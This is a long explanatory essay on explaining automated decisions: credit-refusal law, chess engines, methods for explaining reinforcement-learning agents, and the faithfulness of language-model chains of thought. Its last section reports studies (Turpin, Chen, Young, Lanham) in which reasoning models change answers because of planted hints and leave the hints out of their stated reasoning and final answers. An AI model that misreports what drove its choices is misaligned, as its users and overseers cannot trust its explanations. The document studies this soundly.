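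Some refusals can be explained without a baseline. If a lender automatically rejects anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it has to give the bankruptcy as the reason. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns it down, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the score covered some of the same facts. These explanations resemble the ones MYCIN gave for not drawing a particular conclusion.

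Many lenders also use another company's credit score as an input to their own. A separate US law requires the lender to disclose the main factors that lowered the outside score. According to the commentary, that disclosure doesn't satisfy Regulation B, because the factors explain the outside score and not the lender's decision.

### Models that do more than add

The commentary's two methods assume that each factor has its own points, but in many machine-learning models the effect of one factor depends on the others. Suppose a model deducts 20 points from applicants who have recently changed both their home and their job, but none from applicants who have changed only one. Undoing either change would restore all 20 points, so each change would seem to account for a loss of 20. Adding these losses gives 40 points, although the applicant lost only 20.

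The Shapley value is a common way to divide the loss. It adds the factors in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. Here it gives 10 points to each change. The total is now right, but an applicant who reads that the new job took away 10 points would actually get back more than 10 without it.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. A footnote adds that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, so the lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible with models that are hard to interpret.

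A second circular, which the CFPB (2024) first released in September 2023, was about lenders who tick the nearest reason on a standard form. In one example, a model refuses people because of their profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender believed that profession affected future income, because that would explain why the lender used the factor without naming the factor. "Purchasing history" would probably also be too vague if the model had marked a customer down for using a certain type of shop.

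The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, the day the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. The withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), because the bureau was still reviewing which documents to keep. The bureau did not question the content of any of them, according to a summary by the consumer law centre NCLC, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025).

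The withdrawal left Regulation B and its commentary in place. Reasons must still accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the text makes no exception for complex models. The bureau no longer says explicitly how this applies to a model that nobody can interpret, or whether lenders must check an approximation before relying on it. A lender that follows the wording closely would probably reach the conclusions stated in the circulars.

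The bureau has since changed other parts of Regulation B. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises a rule of April 2026 under which lenders are no longer liable for policies that merely have unequal effects on different groups. The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress. A second rule, in May, removed reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans, which will make it harder to compare a lender's stated reasons across many businesses. Neither summary mentions any change to the duty to give applicants reasons.

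### What European law accepts

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered what this requires in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025). An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release, an Austrian court had already found against Dun & Bradstreet, which had given the customer neither the information nor a sufficient reason for withholding it.

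Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied the assessment. But the law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score falls under these rules when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. The CJEU had settled that in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

The court ruled that the company had to explain to the customer the procedure and principles by which it had used the customer's data to reach the result. This does not require disclosing the algorithm, according to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A complicated formula would not be enough anyway, because most people couldn't understand it. If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the disputed information to a court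 or data protection authority, which privately weighs both sides' interests.

The judgment also suggests that a counterfactual test might be enough, in which people are told how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The woman who was refused a loan could learn that a perfect payment history would have been just enough to pass, but that no length of time at her address would have been. She would probably find that more useful than the words "time at address", but it wouldn't show her the weights or whether they were sensible.

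Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of decisions that organisations make using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the person affected can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender would presumably have to explain whether its staff could overrule the score, which a list of factors would not reveal. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it may add little for people the GDPR protects.

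Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amendment to the Act took effect that postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so on a literal reading it kept its date. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk appear to have been postponed too, so people may have trouble relying on it before December 2027.

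### Chess engines and the limits of a readable score

A lender decides by calculating a score from facts about an applicant. A chess engine, a program that chooses moves, scores positions that have not arisen yet, which makes its choices harder to explain even when people can read every part of the score.

Until 2020, Stockfish, a free chess engine and one of the strongest, scored positions with a formula that its developers had written by hand. A command printed the result as a table with rows for material (the pieces on the board), mobility, king safety, threats and so on, and separate values for White and Black. Some rows were not calculated as simple sums, but a user could still subtract one position's table from another's, much as with the delivery routes. The developers had tuned many of the weights automatically by having versions of the engine play each other, so often the only justification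 for a weight was that the engine won more games with it.

The table explained how the engine rated a position, but not why it chose a move. Suppose an engine can either take a pawn or move its king to a safer square. Its scores are in pawns:

| Move | Score straight after the move | Score after best play by both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Take the pawn | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Move the king | 0.0 | +0.3 |

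The engine moves its king because taking the pawn would lose a knight, worth about three pawns, a few moves later. Straight after the moves, taking the pawn scores higher on the formula. To find the reason for the choice, a reader has to apply the same subtraction to the positions at the end of the two lines. There, moving the king first is ahead by 2.3 points, 2 of which are material. With less time to search, the same engine with the same weights would have taken the pawn.

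Even the final positions are only two of perhaps millions the engine examined. At each turn it assumes the side to move will pick its best option, so a move's score comes from a long series of choices, not a sum. An engine can usually show why a move is bad by giving the opponent's strongest reply, as in "if you take the pawn, you lose the knight". To show a move is good, it needs an answer to every reply. Nobody would read all those answers, so the person sees one line of play and has to trust that the engine checked the others.

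Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, added a small neural network trained on millions of examples to evaluate positions. In matches against the previous version, it typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. It kept the hand-written formula for positions in which one side was far ahead, where the formula's speed mattered more than its accuracy.

The developers removed the formula in July 2023, and the first release without it was Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024. In their note on the change, they explained that the formula had become unimportant to the engine's strength but still took up about a quarter of the code. Removing it lowered the engine's rating by roughly 2 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate strength, a negligible loss.

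Stockfish can still print an evaluation, but without the named rows. It now splits the network's score into one number for material and another for everything positional, and it shows a value for each piece except the kings. To find a piece's value, it takes the piece off the board and evaluates the position again. This is much like Debrief's method and has the same weakness, because if two rooks guard the same vital square, removing either one may change the score very little. Researchers have found concepts such as king safety inside AlphaZero, another neural chess program, but Stockfish doesn't print any such concepts. A user may see that White's position is worth half a pawn more than White's pieces alone, but not whether the extra comes from a safer king or from better pawns.

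## How can the choices of a trained agent be put into words?

Stockfish's network only scores positions, and ordinary code still searches through the moves. Other agents learn their whole policy through reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives numbers called rewards when things go well or badly, and gradually learns to predict how much reward each action will lead to. Suppose a robot in a corridor earns 10 points for reaching the exit, and each step of delay multiplies their value by 0.9. After enough attempts, it predicts 10 for the step that reaches the exit, 9 for the step before it and 8.1 for the step before that. Three steps from the exit, it goes on because it predicts 8.1 for that and about 6.6 for turning back. In a small game the predictions fit in a table, while in a larger one a neural network calculates them, often using millions of adjustable numbers. Nobody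 wrote a rule about exits and the robot hasn't stored one, so a translator like MYCIN's would have no rules to translate.

### Borrowing a person's words

One way to put a trained agent's choices into words is to explain its behaviour as if a person had done it, ignoring how the agent decides. *Rationalization* (2017) proposed this method and tried it on *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river on floating logs. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reports that in this early phase, 12 players explained 225 of their moves, and a hand-written grammar produced similar sentences to train the system on.

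Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, replaced the grammar with remarks from real players. They collected explanations of more than 2,000 moves from 60 players. The game paused for ten seconds after each move so that the player could say why they had made it, and software transcribed the answer. A neural network then learned to translate the state of the game and the latest move into an explanation like one a player would give. When the frog moved right, for example, one version produced "I moved right to be more centered", adding that this left more time to react to cars.

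To test these sentences, Ehsan and colleagues showed 128 people five videos of single moves. Each video came with a reason from the network, a randomly chosen remark from the players, and a remark that three researchers had picked as the best for that move. People rated how much each one made them confident in the character, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand it. They rated the network's reasons above the random remarks and below the hand-picked ones.

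These ratings measure plausibility. They could not have measured faithfulness, because human players, not a trained agent, chose the moves in the videos. One participant judged the reasons by whether they would have given the same ones.

The method would have the same problem with a real agent. The network that writes the sentences receives the board, the frog's position, the last move and the number of lives left, but nothing about how the agent chose. Two agents that made the same move for opposite reasons would therefore get the same sentence.

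Ehsan and colleagues had found that an agent could learn to play well while seeing only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog. They gave one version of the sentence-writing network that same window and another the whole board. When 65 people compared the two, 48 said the whole-board version made them more confident in the agent, and 15 chose the other. They liked its apparent planning and awareness. But an agent that sees only the small window can't base a move on a log on the far side of the board, so most people preferred the version that could mention things the agent had never seen.

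Ehsan and colleagues say that their rationales need not reveal how the agent decides, and that people who need a deeper explanation may have to add other techniques. A language model can now write similar rationales without learning from any players, which makes the method easier to use but no more faithful to how the agent decides. Neither kind of rationale counts as an explanation by Langley's standard.

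### Which pixels mattered

A saliency map is at least based on the agent's own network. To make one, a program blurs or masks a small patch of the screen, runs the network again and records how much its output changes. Doing this for every patch gives a heat map of the screen. Masking patches is much like Debrief's method of removing one fact at a time. Some versions instead calculate the network's sensitivity to each pixel directly. The map contains no words, so a person has to look at it and supply the reason.

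Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested how well people do this. In the game *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A well-known claim is that trained agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. One of the paper's saliency maps was bright around the tunnel, which seemed to support the claim. Atrey and colleagues then moved the bricks sideways in an editable version of the game. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the bright area should have followed the tunnel. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

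They ran two more tests on *Amidar*, a maze game with enemies:

- **Enemies.** Those close to the player seemed to be brighter on the map. Over 1,000 frames, distance turned out to have almost nothing to do with brightness, and moving the enemies nearer or further away made almost no difference.
- **The displayed score.** This was often as bright as the player's own figure, so the agent might have been using it to find its way. Atrey and colleagues tampered with the score in four ways. This harmed the agent's play to different degrees, often by getting it killed early, but the score's brightness followed nearly the same course each time.

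The score affected what the agent did, but the map did not show which changes to the score would do harm. Part of the difficulty is that blurring a patch produces a picture that could never occur in the game, so the network may be reacting to the strangeness of the picture rather than to the loss of what was blurred.

Few researchers had run such checks. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty of them tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is hard to see what experiment could disprove this.

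The tests covered one type of trained agent in two games. The *Breakout* result is evidence only against a general habit of aiming at tunnels, so the agent may still aim at tunnels in one part of the wall. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which someone then has to test by changing the game. That seems right, so the explanation should be based on the test rather than the map.

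### What the other choice would have led to

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, avoid the network's inner workings and compare outcomes instead. Their example is an agent that crosses a grid containing a forest, some traps and a monster. A person asks why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up. The method answers in four steps:

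1. It turns the person's suggestion into a bonus for the suggested actions and adds this to the agent's own predictions. If *Q* is the predicted value of taking action *a* in state *s*, then *Q*(foil) = *Q*(learned) + *Q*(bonus).
2. It simulates both policies for a fixed number of steps, using a model of how the world responds to each action.
3. It translates the simulated states and actions into concepts such as "next to the monster" or "in the forest", which classifiers have learned to recognise.
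4. It reports the consequences that one policy has and the other doesn't.

The bonus fades as the simulated agent gets further from where it started. At a distance *d*, its weight is e^(−(*d*/σ)²), where σ is a distance that the designer chooses. The weight is 0.37 at a distance of σ and about 0.0001 at three times that distance. The simulated agent follows the person's suggestion at first and then returns to its usual behavior. It can also skip a suggested action if doing so lets it take more of the suggested actions later. The answer may therefore describe a slightly different route from the one the person had in mind.

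Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which helped them understand the agent more. People tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action, and they wanted plenty of information. The study measured only preferences. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that explanations of single actions may have seemed trivial because the best move on the study's simple grid was usually obvious. They left testing the method on complex tasks to future work.

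This resembles forcing the hospital robot's planner to use the lift. But a planner looks ahead and compares plans, while an agent like this one simulates nothing when it acts. It relies on predictions that sum up its past experience and may be wrong. Suppose the agent had bad luck on the right-hand side of the grid during training and has avoided it ever since. The simulation might show that the right-hand route is just as safe, leaving no difference in consequences to report. The faithful answer would be that the agent's prediction for that side is too low.

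### Splitting the reward

Reward decomposition uses the predictions themselves. The technique, which Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues published in 2019, takes advantage of the fact that programmers often build a reward out of several parts. A delivery robot might earn points for parcels and lose points for bumping into people and for using energy. Instead of learning one prediction for the total, the robot learns one for each part, adds them up and takes the action with the highest sum. At a junction, its predictions might look like this:

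| Part of the reward | Go left | Go right | Lead of left over right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered | 8.0 | 6.5 | +1.5 |
| Bumping into people | −2.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Energy used | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Total | 5.0 | 4.7 | +0.3 |

The robot goes left because the expected gain from delivering more parcels that way narrowly outweighs the expected loss from extra bumps and energy use. This explanation uses the same subtraction as the one for the delivery routes scored by hand-written weights. When the reward has many parts, Juozapaitis and colleagues keep the explanation short by giving only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined.

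All the predictions have to be about the same future behaviour. If the energy prediction were based on the robot saving energy from then on, and the parcel prediction on the robot rushing, their sum would not be the value of either behaviour. The method therefore trains every part on what the robot will do when it maximises the total.

This explanation is faithful because the robot calculates these numbers and uses them to choose. If someone deleted the parcel prediction, the robot would go right. But the table doesn't show why the robot expects 8.0 points' worth of parcels on the left. That figure comes from a neural network and might depend on the map, the time of day or a quirk of the training. The method also requires a programmer to split the reward into parts before training, so it doesn't work for an agent that is rewarded only for winning.

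### Agents built to give reasons

Some researchers have designed the agent itself to be explainable. In *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021) trained an agent to play text adventures such as *Zork*, in which the player reads descriptions and types commands. The agent keeps a list of facts about the game, and when it chooses an action, part of its network gives each fact a weight, called attention. Templates turn the facts with the most attention into English. When the agent takes a jewelled egg from a nest, its explanation is that the egg is interactable, which is true but not very informative. Attention also has a similar weakness to saliency, because a high weight shows that the network drew on a fact but not that the agent would have acted differently without it.

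The agent also looks for longer-range reasons in records of hundreds of its own games. If it took the egg in every game in which it later opened the egg, opening the egg becomes a candidate reason for taking it. A language model trained on people's games then removes steps that a human player would be unlikely to take, which Peng and colleagues hoped would make the explanations more natural. Because this filter selects steps that are plausible for a human, it would be especially likely to remove a strange habit that really did shape the agent's play. People unfamiliar with the games rated the explanations above those of other methods, and the agent played as well as the best comparable agents.

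Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, gave their agent a separate memory for situations that its main network predicted poorly. After training, the agent lists each memory that contributed more than half of a prediction during one run, along with the action it took. In a maze, this produces a handful of important moves. New agents that received the list learned faster, so it contains useful information. But the list doesn't give reasons for the decisions, and a situation appears on it because the main network predicted it poorly.

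### Copying the policy into a tree

A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, trained to copy an agent's policy in a form people can read. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Training a surrogate requires only a record of what the agent did in various situations, while the methods above require access to the agent's network or predictions, or an agent with a special design.

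Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, combine a surrogate with a language model:

1. They train a tree on the agent's recorded actions. Then they let the tree act, find out what the agent would have done in the situations the tree got into, and train it again on those as well. Without this step, a single wrong move could take the tree somewhere it had never learned about.
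2. To explain an action, they follow the tree from the top and list the conditions on the way to that action.
3. They give the list to a language model, with a description of the task and three sample explanations, and ask it why the agent acted as it did.

One test of this used a simulated disaster site with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. Under one policy, the two explore every room before doing anything else. Under another, they deal with rubble and victims as they find them. Sometimes both policies lead to the same move. In 20 such cases where the agents were following the exploration policy, GPT-4 identified the policy 90% of the time when given the conditions from the decision tree, but never when given examples of the agents' behaviour instead. With the examples, it described the agents as trying to rescue people, which most readers would probably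 assume too.

The conditions therefore did a good job of stopping the language model from describing what a sensible agent would do. They helped less with details, and in the same 20 cases GPT-4 named the right destination only 35% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also used hand-written heuristic rules as the policies in this test so that they would know the true reasons. That makes the accuracy figures trustworthy, but they may not carry over to neural networks.

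The language model can also add things that aren't true. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports invented facts or reasoning in 0% to 15% of explanations based on the tree, depending on the situation, and in 12% to 60% of explanations when the language model had no information about the agent's behaviour. In the 2025 study, 29 participants predicted the agent's next move more accurately with the tree-based explanations than with none, but they could not reliably tell which explanations contained something false. A program would therefore have to check for false content, as with Winikoff's lists of reasons.

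Even a true explanation leaves out most of the conditions behind an action. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the engineer moves one room east. The tree reached that action through 32 conditions, mostly that a certain room had no rubble or that the engineer wasn't in it. The expert who wrote the sample explanation used only one, that there was rubble two rooms to the east. Most people would choose that condition too, but the tree doesn't rank it above the others, since all 32 had to hold. The expert didn't mention another condition, that a different room also contained rubble.

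The 2023 version let people ask follow-up questions, such as what the agent would have done if something had been different. The language model was given only the conditions that led to the agent's action. If one of those had been different, the agent might have followed a branch of the tree that the language model had not been given, so the model's answer would have been a guess. Changing the situation and running the agent again would be more reliable.

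### When the copy and the agent disagree

The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of situations in which it chooses the same action as the policy it copies. A fidelity of 95% sounds high, but agents act many times in a row. If each step is independent, the chance that the surrogate agrees with the agent on all of 20 steps is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. Zhang and colleagues measured the fidelity of their trees over 5,000 runs, and the same calculation can be applied to some of their results:

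| Agent | Fidelity of the tree | Chance of agreeing 20 times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on a fixed route | 100% | 100% |
| Engineer who clears rubble on finding it | 96.4% | 48% |
| Engineer who explores first | 82.9% | 2% |
| Pac-Man player | 77.9% | 0.7% |
| Agent looking for a red ball (BabyAI) | 75.0% | 0.3% |

In practice, errors at different steps aren't independent. A tree that misses part of the policy will probably be wrong whenever that part comes up and right for long stretches in between. This raises the chance of a perfect run, but it also concentrates the errors in particular kinds of situation, which may well be the unusual ones that people ask about.

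Zhang and colleagues avoid the worst errors by explaining an action only when the tree predicts it correctly. That would leave more than a fifth of the Pac-Man player's moves unexplained. A tree can also predict an action correctly but give the wrong reason for it. The delivery robot described earlier turns left on odd dates and right on even ones. If the building held a market on odd dates that filled the right-hand corridor, a tree could predict every turn by checking whether that corridor was crowded. Its fidelity would be 100%, but its explanation would be wrong, because the robot would still turn left on an odd date if the corridor were cleared.

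### Rudin's case for readable models

If a tree can copy a network well enough to explain it, people might as well use the tree. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a broader version of this argument in 2019. She was writing about high-stakes decisions such as bail and medical treatment, and argued that people should stop explaining opaque models and use readable ones from the start. Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

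- An explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original.
- A person who relies on an explanation that is right 90% of the time can't tell which cases belong to the other 10%. When something goes wrong, the fault may lie in the model or in the explanation, so there are two things to check instead of one.
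- Many people assume that readable models are less accurate. Rudin holds that this is often false when the inputs are meaningful facts, such as a person's age and criminal record. One of her examples is a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences. It predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial scoring tool that American courts use and whose formula is secret.
- A set of data usually allows many different models that are about equally accurate. When there are many, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

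The first point applies fully to surrogates, but not to reward decomposition. Reward decomposition isn't wrong anywhere, because it reports numbers that the agent really uses. The argument doesn't apply to it because it is an incomplete explanation.

Letting a readable policy act and comparing its score with the original network's is a fairer test of its performance than measuring its fidelity, which is how often it chooses the same action as the network. The usual objection to readable policies is that they lose too much performance, and Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason for keeping the network and explaining it with a separate tree. In the worst case, their trees chose a different action from the network a quarter of the time, which seems to support the objection. But an agent in an open room can often go left or right with the same result, and a tree that differs from the network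 only there would do just as well.

Osbert Bastani and colleagues ran this test in 2018. They trained trees to copy neural networks, giving more weight to situations in which a mistake would have worse consequences. Their tree for the video game *Pong* had 769 nodes and won with a perfect score. Its input was the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles, which another program had already extracted from the pixels. A tree of that size contains 384 questions, too many for anyone to hold in mind, but if it were perfectly balanced, a single move would depend on only about nine of them.

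This partly answers a second objection, that readable policies grow too large to follow. Doctors could follow MYCIN's answers because each one used only a few of its rules. When a policy is large, predicting what it will do in general is much harder than explaining what it has just done. But if each decision takes 32 conditions, as in the search-and-rescue example, even the explanation of one move becomes hard to follow.

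### Policies written as programs

Programs can often express a policy more briefly than trees, because they can include arithmetic. Also in 2018, Abhinav Verma and colleagues searched for short programs that could drive a car in a racing simulator. The best ones checked something simple, such as whether the car was near the middle of the track, and used the result to choose between two formulas for steering or acceleration. They were slower than a neural network on the training track, but drove more smoothly and did better on tracks not used in training. The programs were still only partly readable, because a search had chosen the constants in their formulas, much as automatic tuning had set many of Stockfish's weights.

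Language models have since made it much easier to find such programs. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has language models rewrite a program again and again and keeps the versions that do best on an automatic test. One result was a formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a job would take a fraction *c* of a machine's free processing capacity and a fraction *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is:

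score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The job goes to a machine with a high score, and anyone who can divide can work out why. Suppose that there are two machines:

| | *c* | *m* | *m*/*c* + *c*/*m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −2.4 |
| Machine B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | −2.8 |

The job goes to machine A, although it would take up less of machine B's free processing capacity, because of the fourth column, which is lowest when the job uses both resources in the same proportion. A machine that has run out of memory can't use its spare processors, so lopsided jobs waste capacity. An engineer can guess this justification, but the formula doesn't include it, and was selected because it scored well on tests. Google reported that the formula recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. The company chose it over a policy from reinforcement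 learning because it performed better and engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behavior.

*AutoHarness* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, went further by having a fairly small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write complete policies as programs for 16 single-player text games. The model revised each program based on its results, and the finished programs then played without any language model. On average, they scored higher than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two larger models that chose every move themselves.

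These results weaken the claim that readable policies must perform worse, at least when the agent receives its situation as a few numbers or a short text. They are less relevant to a robot that relies on a camera. Google researchers showed in 2022 that a language model could write control programs for robots, but those programs called separate neural networks to find objects. Such a robot can truthfully report that it reached left because the bowl was on the left. But if the network mistakes a hat for a bowl, the program has no record of why.

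Rudin's advice therefore seems sound for any agent that bases its choices on a fairly small number of meaningful facts. Before using a neural network for such a task, a team should try to find a readable program that does as well. For an agent that has to see, it is probably best to have an opaque network supply the facts and a readable program make the decisions.

A program written by a language model also comes with comments in plain English. These need the same caution as JEMAH's rule descriptions, because the program runs the same whether or not the comments are right. An explainer should translate the lines that ran and leave the comments out. The program contains no record of why the language model wrote one line and not another. The model will give a reason if asked, but that reason comes from a neural network with no written rules of its own.

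## Do the reasons a language model gives match what drove its choice?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time, basing each piece on all the text so far, including what it has just written. Models do better on hard questions when they first write out their working, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which can write many pages of working before they answer or act.

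MYCIN's explanations matched its reasoning because the program translated the same rules that it ran. A language model's chain of thought is already in plain English, but nothing ties its sentences to the network's calculations in that way. A sentence can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input for the next one. Anything else in the input can also affect the answer, whether or not the chain of thought mentions it.

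### Three records of one booking

Suppose an assistant built on a language model books a traveller onto the 9:40 train instead of the 9:10. Someone who wants to know why might have three records to look at:

| Record | Example | What it can show about causes |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, written before the booking | "The 9:10 involves a change at Crewe, so the 9:40 is better" | A possible cause, because the model had this sentence in front of it when it booked |
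| Explanation, written when the traveller asks | "I chose the 9:40 because it was cheaper" | No direct evidence, because the booking came first |
| Log of actions | Searched for trains, opened the page for the 9:40, paid | What the model did and what information it had |

The log is the hardest of these to dispute. It can rule out reasons, even though it doesn't contain any. If the assistant never saw a fare for the 9:10, it can't have compared the prices.

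The explanation might still be right, but the model writes it by reading the conversation and producing a likely reason. Sometimes it does this without its chain of thought, because some systems delete that between messages. It is then much like the network that wrote remarks for the *Frogger* player. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a sceptical paper about such explanations, notes that asking for the explanation together with the answer can make a model's predictions worse. In that case, the explanation may be for a decision the model wouldn't otherwise have made.

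Without an experiment, we can't tell whether the sentence about Crewe caused the booking that followed it or rationalised a choice the model would have made anyway, perhaps because the 9:40 was at the top of the search results.

### Planted hints

Researchers can add an irrelevant detail to a question, then check whether it changes the model's answer and whether the model's chain-of-thought explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a few solved multiple-choice examples before each question, and in one version they reordered the answer options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models began to favour (A), and biases of this kind lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations for answers that had followed a bias and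 found only one that mentioned it.

One question was whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". The model normally said it was, because the phrase refers to the 18-yard box. When the answer to every example in the prompt was (A), and "implausible" was option (A), the model said it was implausible, because the phrase probably came from American football or golf.

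Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic updated the test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint, such as an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

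Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought openly depended on the hint. It did in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size made little difference, but the type of hint made a lot:

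| What the hint claimed | Answers it influenced | Share that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

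The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to position (A), which rarely had any effect.

These percentages depend heavily on the judge. Young also used a keyword search, with a panel of three language models for the unclear cases, which put the overall figure at 82.6%. For the professor hint, this method gave 97.3%, while Claude's judgments gave 53.9%. The keyword search passed any chain of thought with a phrase like "the professor believes", whereas Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor. If a chain of thought mentions the professor, works through some chemistry and reaches the professor's answer, it discloses the hint but gives the chemistry as the reason. Sensible people could disagree about whether that is faithful.

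DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in Chen's. Young suggests that the newer hints were blunter, that the judge was more lenient, and that the model may have changed between the studies. Neither score is very useful as a general measure of how far to trust DeepSeek-R1. Comparing models within one study is more informative.

Some of the chains of thought that left out the hint may have been truthful, because the model may have changed its answer by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and Young asked each question only once without a hint. Suppose a model would change its answer by chance on 9% of questions, with the changes spread evenly across the three other options. It would then switch to the hinted answer by chance on 3% of questions. The hint about the model's earlier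 answer worked in only 11% of runs, so chance would account for more than a quarter of its apparent successes. Young set the models to make their answers as repeatable as possible, which should reduce this problem, but extra words in a question can still change the answer when the model is close to choosing another option.

Young's use of only wrong hints also matters. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A hint that conflicts with the model's own reasoning presumably gives it more to comment on.

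Users often see only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, hints appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that the models suppress what they have recognised. That may be too strong, because their instructions were to select exactly one answer, and a single-letter reply has no room for reasons. Still, someone who saw only the reply wouldn't learn about the hint.

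Models also give unfaithful reasoning when there are no hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for this by asking questions in both directions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. A model that answers yes both times, with a plausible argument for each, probably didn't base its answers on either argument. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of pairs, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. The same Claude model had failed to mention three-quarters of Chen's hints, so a good score on one test is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

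### Changing the reasoning

Another way to test a chain of thought is to damage it and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting the chain short or inserting mistakes into it. The results varied widely by task. On three of eight sets of questions, removing the chain of thought changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time, but on a set of algebra problems it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

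A chain of thought can pass this test and still be a bad explanation. The remark about American football may well have led the model to its answer about Rooney, and deleting it might have changed the answer. But the model probably wouldn't have made the remark without the run of (A)s, which the chain of thought didn't mention.

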